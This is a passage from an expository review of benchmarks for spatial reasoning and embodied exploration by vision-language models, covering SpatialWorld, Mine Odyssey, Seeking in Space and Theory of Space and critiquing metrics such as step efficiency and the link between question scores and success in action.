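Liu and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the scene as it changes over several rounds. Their evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1% on an easier task, in which the model has to detect and fix a single error in one step. But scene success would be low even with perfect tracking, since independent repairs that each succeed 72.1% of the time would clear only 27% of scenes with four errors. The repair rate is better evidence, because it should have stayed near 0.72 if only the number of errors had changed, and it fell to 0.411. The one-step task may also have been easier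 in other ways, for example by letting the model specify the fix less precisely.

The team tested the effect of a larger context window on only one model, Kimi-K2.5, using 100 examples. The model wrote more and took more turns, but its repair and success rates hardly changed.

SpatialAct accepts more final arrangements than iVISPAR, because a room can be free of errors in many different arrangements. Its scores also don't measure whether a repair is sensible. Under the formulas as printed, a model that removed an overlap by shrinking a sofa to an unrealistic size would get the same credit as one that moved it aside. An evaluator could prevent this by limiting how much objects may change in size, or by also measuring how much of the original room the model left unchanged.

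## Having the model explore a scene

In iVISPAR and SpatialAct, the pictures show the whole board or scene, so the model never has to search for anything. But someone standing in a kitchen doorway can't see the bedroom, the inside of the refrigerator or the floor behind the table. This is called partial observability, meaning that no single view shows everything a task depends on. The model then has to choose where to look next and remember what it has already seen.

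When a model is given a photograph or a recorded video, someone else has already chosen what it sees. The people who filmed the rooms in VSI-Bench, for example, decided where to walk and where to point the camera. A model that answers questions about their videos correctly may still be unable to find the evidence it needs when it has to explore an unfamiliar room itself.

### A loop with a hidden state

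Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialWorld*, describe exploration as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In one of their tasks, the model has to throw a rotten lettuce in the bin:

- The state is the position and condition of everything in the simulated kitchen, including where the model is. The model never sees it directly.
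- The observation is the image from the model's current position.
- An action is one command, such as moving forward or picking up the lettuce.
- The goal is a condition on the state, in this case that the lettuce is in the bin.

Each action changes the state and produces a new image, as in iVISPAR, but here the model itself has to declare the task finished. A program then checks whether the state meets the goal.

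The model also needs its memory. If it passes the bin on its way to the lettuce, its record of earlier steps is the only place the bin's location is stored.

### 760 tasks in eight simulators

SpatialWorld came out in June 2026 and has 760 tasks. Most take place indoors, in hand-designed rooms (AI2-THOR), program-generated houses (ProcTHOR) or a simulator of household routines (VirtualHome). Others involve driving or walking through a city, flying over one, or cooperating with other agents. The remaining 105 are games, such as mazes and Rubik's Cube.

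The model receives one first-person image per step, with no depth data, map or list of objects, and replies with a text command. It can look back at the last 30 turns. Gao and colleagues tested 15 models that had no special training. GPT-5 had the highest average, 17.4%, and Qwen-3.5 was the best downloadable model, with 14.1%. The total for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table is calculated from its other scores.

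| | Tasks | GPT-5 | Qwen-3.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily household | 350 | 14.9% | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| Work and study | 59 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| Entertainment (physical) | 68 | 10.3% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Travel | 132 | 6.8% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Social collaboration | 46 | 34.8% | 19.6% | 8.7% |
| Games | 105 | 36.4% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| All | 760 | 17.4% | 14.1% | 13.3% |

The ranking changes from one domain to the next, but some leads are small. In physical entertainment, Qwen-3.5 leads by nine tasks to seven. The differences within the games are much larger. GPT-5 solved 65% of the flat mazes and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5%, but on the puzzles about counting blocks from three views, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40% and GPT-5 solved none.

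The 17.4% combines success rates with partial credit from the game Snake, on which GPT-5 scored 91.2. Without Snake, GPT-5 solved about 15% of the tasks.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from having to move around. The models solved 50.2% of the tasks that only required acting on objects, but 4.2% of those that also required navigation. The tasks with navigation are also longer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so the gap doesn't measure exploration alone. Gao and colleagues had people complete the tasks to confirm that they were possible, but don't report a human success rate.

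### Why step efficiency can mislead

SpatialWorld's main measure is the task success rate. The second is step efficiency, which compares the model with a person who did the same task:

step efficiency = average over solved tasks of (steps in the human run / steps the model took)

Failed tasks don't count at all, and this can make a better model look worse.

Suppose a test has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. One model solves only the easy tasks, with an efficiency of 0.9, so its average over the tasks it solved is 0.9. Another solves the easy tasks just as efficiently and also solves the hard ones, with an efficiency of 0.5. Its average is (10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 20, or 0.7. The second model has a lower efficiency score even though it did at least as well on every task.

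SpatialWorld reports a similar result. GPT-5 solved 16 of the 46 tasks that involve cooperation between agents, more than any other model, but with an average efficiency of only 0.146. Those 16 successes lowered its efficiency on physical tasks (everything except the games) from 0.68 to 0.59. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had an efficiency of 0.87 but solved 4.9% of the physical tasks, about a third as many as GPT-5.

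Gao and colleagues warn against comparing efficiency between models with very different success rates. They do compare Kimi-K2.5 (9.2% success, 0.584 efficiency) with GPT-5.4 (6.6% success, 0.745 efficiency), and conclude that Kimi relies more on trial and error. That may be right, but Kimi solved about 60 physical tasks while GPT-5.4 solved 43, and the extra tasks may have been harder. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both models solved.

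Another remedy is to count failures as zero, as described for rearrangement tests. In the example with 20 tasks, the scores become 0.45 and 0.70, which puts the models in the right order. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 would score about 0.054 and 0.049.

### How newer models explore

The newest models in SpatialWorld date from spring 2026, and several later models do far better on other exploration tests. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 real places that players have rebuilt in Minecraft, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. In each of the 180 tasks, the model must visit 2 to 12 named places in order, finding doors, stairs and ladders on the way.

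The team measured efficiency by the distance covered. For each task, SPL (success weighted by path length) is the length of a reference route divided by the length of the model's route, capped at 1, or 0 if the model fails. The last column shows the average efficiency on solved tasks alone, which is the average SPL divided by the success rate.

| | Success | SPL | Efficiency on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
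| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.6% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 0.12 | 0.49 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first by SPL. By the measure in the last column, Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of Astra, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is level with Astra even though it finished fewer than a third as many tasks.

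These success rates aren't comparable with SpatialWorld's, because in Mine Odyssey the model can open a map of the area it has explored, sees a marker when it comes within 32 blocks of a destination, and has up to 500 steps. Even so, more than half of the failed attempts ended before the model reached the first destination.

*SpaceAct* (2026), another test of action and active perception, ranks the top two models in the opposite order. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%. The other seven models averaged 25.6%, and random valid moves solved 6.8%. Apart from the average, these percentages are all consistent with a set of 44 tasks, which would put the top two only four tasks apart.

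*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that Astra found the target in 82% of object searches in simulated homes, but took substantial detours.

### Exploring to answer a question

Embodied question answering lies between visual question answering and these tasks. The model explores a scene and then answers a question about it, so the evaluator scores an answer rather than a final state. In the version that *World-in-World* (2025) describes, the model can make up to 250 small movements and must decide when it has seen enough.

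A model may answer wrongly in such a test because it didn't find the evidence, forgot it, or reasoned badly about it. Liu and colleagues separated these causes in *Seeking in Space*, the study with the mirrored questions about a stool and a washing machine. Its 994 questions cover 72 scanned indoor scenes. The model has 40 steps to move between positions where real photographs were taken. It can always see the starting photograph, the eight most recent ones, and a written record of its moves.

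The team then gave each model the same questions with photographs from other sources. One set came from a random walk of 40 steps and another from the shortest route that shows all the evidence.

| | No photographs | Random walk | Own exploration | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1 | 61.8 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.6 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 80.9 |
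| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44.2 | 61.4 | 55.1 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1 | 56.9 | 31.2 | 73.4 |
| SenseNova-SI-1.2-8B | 34.9 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 34.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol lost 21 points when it had to find the evidence itself. Despite its spatial training, SenseNova-SI did no better with the ideal photographs than with none, so better exploration wouldn't have helped it.

GPT-6.1 Terra scored 6 points below a random walk, but the random walk had an advantage because all its photographs stayed visible, while Terra could see only its most recent ones. When Liu and colleagues limited the random walk to the same number of recent photographs, Terra scored 17 points above it, and Sol's lead grew from 7 points to 26. Terra had searched well but did not keep track of what it had found. When asked at the end where objects were, it gave a position for 91.4% of those still visible in its photographs, but only 14.6%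 of those it had seen earlier and could no longer see.

Qwen3.8-27B scored lower after exploring than with no photographs. Much of the difference comes from the rules. Models had to answer when they had no photographs, but after exploring they could reply that they couldn't tell, and Qwen answered only 53.7% of the answerable questions. By contrast, in 37.4% of its episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it had never seen one of the objects but answered anyway. Declining an answerable question earns nothing, so guessing raises the score. Guessing is also why the model with the highest score after exploring never identified an unanswerable question. Terra identified 84.1% of them.

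People scored 82.5% on a sample of the questions, but they answered from chosen photographs and didn't explore, so the benchmark has no human baseline for exploration.

### Asking for the map at every step

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, tested what a model believes about a layout while it is still exploring. They generated 100 scenes, each with three connected rooms and 12 objects. The model got the object names and up to 20 steps to turn, look around or go to an object it could see. Its only task was to learn the layout. After each step, the team asked it to map the position and direction of every object seen so far.

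After exploring, the model answers questions that depend on the layout, such as what it would see from a certain spot. The team also gave the models a record of exploration by a simple script, which turned at each location to see everything and took about nine steps.

| With images | Own exploration | Scripted exploration | Steps in own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | no figure | 9.8 |
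| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 57.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6 | 43.1 | 19.6 |

The models took more steps than the script but gathered less information. GPT-5.2 tended to go straight to each new door, leaving the current room half explored. The human figures come from only three people and five scenes, but the gap is far too large for the small sample to matter.

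The maps show where some of the errors arose. For positions, the score is

share of objects on the map × e^(−error / L)

where the error is the typical distance between the mapped and true positions, and L is the typical distance of the objects from the map's origin. A map with 9 of the 12 objects, an error of 1 and an L of 5 scores 0.75 × e^(−0.2), or 0.61.

GPT-5.2 scored 72.4 out of 100 for the positions of objects it had just seen for the first time, but 42.0 for its final map. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overwrites correct positions with wrong ones. Objects that the model never found also lower the final score, so overwriting can't explain the whole drop. Their stability measure tests for overwriting more directly, by checking whether each earlier object's position is at least as accurate as it was one step before. For GPT-5.2, this was true 56.4% of the time. A model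 that estimated every position afresh at each step would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2 hardly seems to have kept a lasting map.

A written map is an imperfect record of a model's spatial understanding, and asking for one before the final questions slightly lowered the scores. Still, with images, each model tended to answer better in scenes where its map was better (correlations of 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini). Given the true map, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly.

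In another test, the team moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and let the model look around again. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5 out of 100 for identifying the objects that had moved, but only 23.9 for those that had turned. GPT-5.2 kept the old direction for 68.9% of the turned objects, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call belief inertia. But with images, both models' judgments of which way objects faced had been close to chance even before any were turned. They may have repeated the old direction because they couldn't detect the change.

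### Choices that change the score

The designers of an exploration test have to decide which commands the model can use. In SpatialWorld, the shortest move is 25 cm in a room and 4 m for a car, so a model can't make small corrections while driving. When Gao and colleagues let models state exact distances and angles instead, some did better and others worse. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra controlled robots better by saying where the gripper should go than by setting the angle of each joint. A low score can therefore reflect a poor set of commands as well as poor spatial understanding.

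The step limit matters just as much. SpatialWorld allows 2g + 10 steps, where g is the number of steps in the human run. If a person looked in the right room first and finished in five steps, the model gets 20, which may be too few if it starts in the wrong room. GPT-5 reached the limit in 63.6% of its failed runs, so a higher limit might have raised its score. A higher limit would have done little for GPT-5.4, because it ended most of its failed runs early, either by wrongly declaring success (32.4%) or by giving up (48.5%). When asked to turn on a laptop, GPT-5.4 stopped after two steps and failed, while GPT-5 kept trying and succeeded after 18.

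The step limit can hide much of what a model can do. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, roughly tripled to 81.9% when it had ten times the usual number of steps. Real robots are less free to keep trying, because long series of attempts run into safety and mechanical limits. Evaluators can report the success rate at several step limits and let readers choose the one that fits their use.

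The program that checks the final state accepts any route to the goal, which suits open-ended exploration, but it tests only the conditions written into it. In one SpatialWorld task, the model must put salmon in the refrigerator and leave the door open. The checker tests only those two conditions, so a model that broke a plate along the way would still pass.

Checking position alone can also be too lenient. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 brought a simulated person to within 20 cm of the target in four of eight sitting tasks, but the person never sat down. In Mine Odyssey, the model must be within 3.5 blocks of the destination and no more than 1.5 blocks above or below it, so standing on the wrong floor usually doesn't count.

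A faulty interface often produces a score that looks plausible for a weak model. In *Seeking in Space*, Kimi-VL omitted one required field from 602 replies. Liu and colleagues accepted those replies because the answers were clear, and the model scored 33.1 without photographs. If they had enforced the format strictly, it would have scored 6.5.

Some faults produce scores that shouldn't be possible. If a person finished a task in ten steps, SpatialWorld's budget allows a model 30, so a model that solves the task has an efficiency of at least 10 / 30, or 0.33. GPT-5's average of 0.146 on the cooperative tasks would require human runs of about two steps, which is hardly enough for several agents to cooperate. The program may have counted steps differently for models and people on those tasks.

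The near-zero scores in the ProcTHOR environment are another reason to look more closely at the results. Of the 15 models, 11 solved no tasks there and the best solved 5.5%. The tasks may be hard, but the published results are also inconsistent. They list GPT-5's success rate in ProcTHOR as 0.0%, but also include a ProcTHOR task that it completed in 97 steps.

The evaluator can catch many of these faults with two simple runs before testing any model. The first replays the recorded human actions, which should pass every check. The second uses a program that declares each task finished without doing anything. If that program passes a task, either the goal was already met at the start or the checker is broken.

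## Whether question scores predict success in action

Someone who needs a model to guide a robot will find many question scores but few action scores. The shortage of action scores matters little if question scores predict success in action. Several studies have measured both on the same models.

### The case for each kind of test

Questions can isolate one skill. A model that goes past its destination may have misinterpreted the view, lost track of an earlier turn, planned badly or failed to detect that it had arrived. Asking which way the camera just turned tests only one of the abilities involved.

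Questions also require fewer model replies than navigation. *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 6,000 questions and 1,500 navigation cases about the same university campus. Qwen3.5-27B needed about 29 replies per navigation case, or about 43,000 in total, compared with 6,000 for the questions. Questions are easier to repeat, too, because every model sees the same images, whereas one different move in an interactive test changes everything the model sees afterwards. Questions also still show a gap between models and people. On the test with the odd view of a room, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 40% and people scored 83%.

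A model can also succeed in action for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues trained a robot controller on household tasks, then put it back in the training scenes and asked for a different object. In 70% of attempts, it went for an object other than the one requested. It had apparently learned what to do in each scene without relying on the instructions, and a success rate on the original instructions would not have shown this.

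People want these models for tasks such as tidying a desk, which require keeping track of where everything is after each move. Questions about a fixed picture don't test this, however hard they are, because answering doesn't change the scene and a mistake doesn't affect the next question. In SpatialAct, the test in which models repair faulty rooms, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 75% on basic spatial questions but cleared only 21% of the scenes.

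Some questions can't be answered from the given picture. In *MG-VQA*, Bhat, Uy and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 600 questions about cluttered tabletops where other objects hide the evidence. The models averaged 36.2% from the image alone, barely above the 32.7% expected without the image. When they could push and grasp objects to look underneath, they averaged 56.8%.

Question scores can be useful even though they don't measure action, as long as the models that do well on them also do well in action.

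### Questions and navigation on one campus

Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 15 outdoor scenes in 3D from video. In each navigation case, a model gets a photograph taken at a goal 5 to 25 m away and has to reach that spot. At each step it sees the views ahead, to the left and to the right, and replies with one or more moves, such as going forward a metre or turning 15 degrees. It also has to declare that it has arrived. Qwen3.5-27B stopped within 5 m of the goal in 34.07% of cases and within 2.5 m in 9.93%.

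The questions cover six skills, with 1,000 questions for each, and most of them come from the models' own navigation runs. These are Qwen3.5-27B's scores:

| What the model has to do | With images | Text only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the moves between successive views | 82.5% | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Choose a view that lies on the way to the goal | 72.2% | 25.7% | 25.0% |
| Judge how the distance to the goal changes | 61.7% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
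| Choose the view that a series of moves would produce | 55.3% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| Keep track of an object while moving | 50.0% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Find a position on a map seen from above | 43.2% | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| Average | 60.8% | 30.4% | 23.3% |

The questions do test vision, because a model can infer little about the answers from the text alone. The exception is the first task, where always giving the most common answer would score 46.6%.

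Zheng and colleagues write that the ranking of eight models by question score broadly matches their ranking by navigation within 5 m, but they give no correlation coefficient. Three of the models show both the match and its limits:

| | Questions | Stopped within 5 m | Stopped within 2.5 m | Came within 5 m at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.1% | 49.6% | 25.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.8% | 34.1% | 9.9% | 36.5% |
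| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.5% | 13.7% | 5.3% | 48.6% |

The models rank in the same order in the first three columns, but the gaps between them differ. Gemini leads Qwen by 2 points on questions and stops within 2.5 m of the goal more than twice as often. InternVL comes near the goal more often than Qwen does, partly because it travels three times as far, but it rarely stops there. None of the six question types covers whether the model has arrived.

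The choice of distance limit affects how the models rank. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between success at 5 m and success at 2.5 m is only 0.77, even though both come from the same runs. There is little reason to expect question scores to predict success in action much better than one measure of that success predicts another.

### A rank correlation for seven models

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

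ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

SpatialAct has enough data to test whether question scores predict success in action. Liu and colleagues gave seven models both the repair task and questions on five basic abilities, such as spatial relations and mental rotation. The question column below shows each model's unweighted average of the five scores.

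| | Questions | Rank | Repair rate | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.8% | 1 | 0.208 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 2 | 0.411 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.6% | 3 | 0.088 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.9% | 4 | −0.099 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 64.3% | 5 | −0.012 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.6% | 6 | 0.032 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.0% | 7 | 0.035 | 4 | 9 |

GPT-5.4 leads Gemini on questions by less than a tenth of a point. The last column adds up to 22, so

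ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (7 × 48) = 0.61

A random ordering of seven models would produce a correlation at least this high about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a link.

The ranks are more informative than the correlation coefficient. The three best models on questions are also the three best at repairs, but the other four rank in reverse order on the two tasks. This is partly because Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B hardly repaired anything and so did little damage, while GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B caused more errors than they fixed. If success means clearing the whole scene, the correlation rises to 0.77, though most of the models' ranks then depend on a handful of scenes.

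Liu and colleagues also report ordinary (Pearson) correlations for each kind of question. All are positive. The highest, 0.82, is between the repair rate and scores on finding and fixing one error in a single step, the task most like the interactive test. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, that correlation falls to 0.69.

### Robots that answer, point and act

Chen and colleagues tested five models both on answering questions about household scenes and on writing programs to control a simulated robot in such scenes. A task counted as finished if the robot carried out the instruction.

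| | Questions | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.8% | 5.1% |

The squared rank differences are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.70. With only five models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance 12% of the time. Again, question scores separate strong models from weak ones but do not predict the order within the strong group. Claude Fable 5.1 is 7 points behind Gemini 3 on questions but 18 points ahead in action, a reversal too large to attribute to chance in 469 attempts.

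Even the broad agreement may have little to do with spatial understanding. All five programs could use the same pointing model and the same VLM to find objects, so much of the difference between the writers probably comes from how well they write and debug code. A model that is better at everything will tend to do better on both tests.

Question scores might instead predict which tasks a single model will fail. Chen and colleagues built a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM extended to output robot movements, on top of Qwen3.5-4B. Across 14 tasks, the robot's success correlated at 0.71 with Qwen's question accuracy and at 0.66 with Qwen's pointing accuracy. In two versions of the robot that received a mark on the target, success correlated more strongly with pointing accuracy than with question accuracy (0.70 against 0.56, and 0.75 against 0.61). Fourteen tasks are too few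 to establish differences of that size, so the evidence that pointing is the better predictor is suggestive at best.

For navigation, question scores were only weakly linked to success across ten tasks. But Qwen scored only 17% to 40% on the navigation questions, where guessing gives 25%. Scores that come mostly from guessing can't predict success, so this result is little evidence about whether a better model's scores would predict it.

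Two other studies suggest that question scores predict success in action. Zhao, in *ManipBench*, reports a strong correlation between models' scores on questions about robot manipulation and trends in real-world tasks. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) reports a positive correlation between spatial reasoning and robotic execution, but its robotic tasks are also multiple-choice questions, so the correlation is between scores on two sets of questions. The same study found that high scores on general single-image benchmarks did not reliably carry over to its robotic scenes.

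### When training raises both scores

Researchers can also train a model to answer spatial questions better and see whether it acts better. Xu (2026), in *StereoVLM*, trained a VLM on pairs of images from two cameras a known distance apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / shift

With cameras 10 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a mug that shifts by 50 pixels between the two images is 2 m away. The model can calculate this without assuming that the mug is normal size, so it would not mistake a doll's-house mug for a full-sized one farther away. The training raised scores on five spatial benchmarks by an average of 3.54 points and success on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for robots, by 4.3 points. *Learning Multi View Spatial Reasoning from Cross View Relations* (Jeong, 2026)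 also reports that training on questions about several views improved both benchmark scores and RoboCasa success.

These gains show that question answering and action can improve together. Showing that one predicts the other would require comparing many kinds of training and finding that those with the largest gains on questions also have the largest gains in action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *VLM4VLA*, with a less encouraging result. They turned VLMs into robot controllers by adding less than 1% new parameters and training each on the same robot data. Starting from a VLM was consistently better than starting from scratch, but a VLM's general ability poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. Extra training on seven skills, including question answering and pointing, did not reliably improve control.

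Some of that inconsistency may be noise, since one of their three simulators had only 96 attempts per model. The robot training also changed every part of the VLM, which may have lost skills it had before. Chen and colleagues took the VLM out of π0.5, a widely used robot controller, and asked it their spatial questions. It scored 0.9%, far below what guessing would score, presumably because it no longer replied in the required form. Yet the same controller design was good enough for them to build their own robot on it, so a low question score evidently doesn't rule out useful action.

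### Gemini 4 Argon's 87% and the videos beside it

Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a set of questions about physical reasoning, which was higher than any other frontier model. Qwen3.6-27B had scored 62.5% six months earlier. GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing on ERQA when it wasn't shown the images, so the wording of the questions can hardly explain Gemini 4 Argon's score.

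Rao published robot demonstrations with the result. In one, Argon controls a four-legged robot with an arm and has to put soda cans in a pedal bin. Argon first builds a simulated copy of the bin and practises there, then has the robot step on the real pedal and drop the cans in. In another, Argon uses a robot arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside.

A success rate wouldn't have shown how Argon did these things. In the prompt for the napkin task, the arm's camera image came with a grid marked in centimetres, a crosshair at the gripper's position and a line along each object's longer side. Argon could also give commands such as grasping at a set of coordinates. It therefore didn't have to estimate distances from a bare photograph, as many spatial questions require. The videos also prove that the task is possible on real hardware, which a simulator score can't do.

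A video can't show how often the robot succeeds. The same film could come from a robot that manages the napkin in one attempt out of ten or in nine. Twenty successes in a row would establish, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 86%. A series of attempts would also show what happens when the mug is further away or the napkin lies behind it.

Argon's success rate in *SpaceAct* doesn't match its position on ERQA. It finished 18 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which was already out when Google announced the ERQA score. The test seems to be small, so the gap is only weak evidence that the two rankings differ.

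### Was it really a spatial failure?

A model can fail an interactive test even when it understands the scene, because it may plan badly, forget something or struggle with the commands. Evaluators can check for this by removing one difficulty at a time.

Presenting a visual question as text removes the need to see. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) gave models simple geometric questions both as pictures and as lists of coordinates, and the models scored 40 points higher with the coordinates. Here the models could do the reasoning but failed to extract the positions from the pictures. As with iVISPAR's text boards, this inference holds only if the text is easy for the models to read.

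Another option is to keep the pictures and add the correct positions, as *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning* (2026) did for questions about videos of rooms. Adding a list of the true 3D boxes raised accuracy by 26.2 points to 94.8%. As in ReconSpatial's route task, where the true map also helped a lot, planning was evidently not the main problem.

For trained robot controllers, finding the target was only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues marked the correct target in the robot's camera image, the share of attempts in which the robot went for the right target rose from 41.6% to 60.3% in new scenes, and from 16.1% to 38.0% when the instruction changed in a familiar scene. These gains are large, but they removed only about a third of the failures in new scenes and a quarter in familiar ones. In tests on a real robot, however, *Spa-Bench* (2026) found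 that performance recovered when the instruction named the target directly instead of describing where it was. Its scenes had at most five objects, so the movements may have been easier.

Zheng and colleagues applied several controls to the same 150 navigation cases, so the controls can be compared. Each figure for the three kinds of help is Qwen3.5-27B's own score plus the reported gain.

| | Stopped within 5 m |
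|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.7% |
| Always choosing the view most similar to the goal photograph | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing after seeing where its proposed moves lead | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with its own position and the goal on a map | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B proposes moves, a program picks the best | 75.3% |
| Shortest path, computed from the goal's true position | 100% |

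The first row gives the random player's results, and the last row gives the optimal player's. Random play doesn't solve these cases, but optimal play does with the available moves, so neither a lenient checker nor an impossible task explains the model's score.

In the row with 75.3%, a program that had the exact distance to the goal chose among Qwen's proposed moves, and in most cases those moves led to the goal. When Qwen made the choice itself, it did only slightly better than before, even though it was given the true view at the end of each proposal. So Qwen can propose good moves but has trouble judging which view is closer to the goal, which is a spatial failure. Having the exact distance may also have helped the program stop in the right place.

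Marking the map was not enough to make Qwen succeed reliably. Marking only the goal lowered its success rate by 2.7 points, and marking only its own position and direction raised it by 4. Marking both raised it by 10 points, but Qwen still failed more than half the time.

The interface could also explain the poor outdoor results, so the researchers ran the same test indoors, keeping the prompts, the turns and the 100-step limit but reducing all distances to a fifth. Qwen3.5-27B stopped within the stricter distance limit in 59.3% of indoor cases, compared with 9.93% outdoors. A model that couldn't handle the commands would have failed in both places. The wording of the instructions had some effect, since removing the navigation advice lowered Qwen's score by 7 points at the 5 m limit. Cleaning up the rendered images had almost no effect.

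None of these controls isolates memory, but an evaluator can do so by pausing a run and asking where the goal or an earlier object is. If the model answers correctly and then moves the wrong way, the error is in planning. If it answered correctly when the object was in view but answers incorrectly ten steps later, it has lost the information. *Theory of Space* requested maps after every step for the same purpose. The evaluator should ask these questions in a copy of the conversation, because writing down an answer can mislead the model or help it remember.

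These checks use short questions with known answers, so an interactive test needs visual question answering to explain its own failures.

### What laboratories publish now

Google's recent releases include both question scores and demonstrations of action, but mostly on different tasks. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented video understanding, tool use and cooperation between several robots as the main advances of a new robotics model. Argon's ERQA score and the videos followed in October. The soda can and napkin tasks in the videos aren't ERQA questions, so a reader can't compare Argon's answers about a scene with its actions in that scene.

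*Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026), published in November, announced a test of how agents reason through visually complex tasks, along with results for Gemini 4 Carbon. The test continues a move towards agent tests already visible in the 2026 model cards from Qwen and OpenAI. But Google describes the tasks as visually complex and does not describe them as spatial, and an agent can work through a difficult document or chart without knowing which objects are behind others. For robotics, the headline result in Google's announcement was still a question-answering score.
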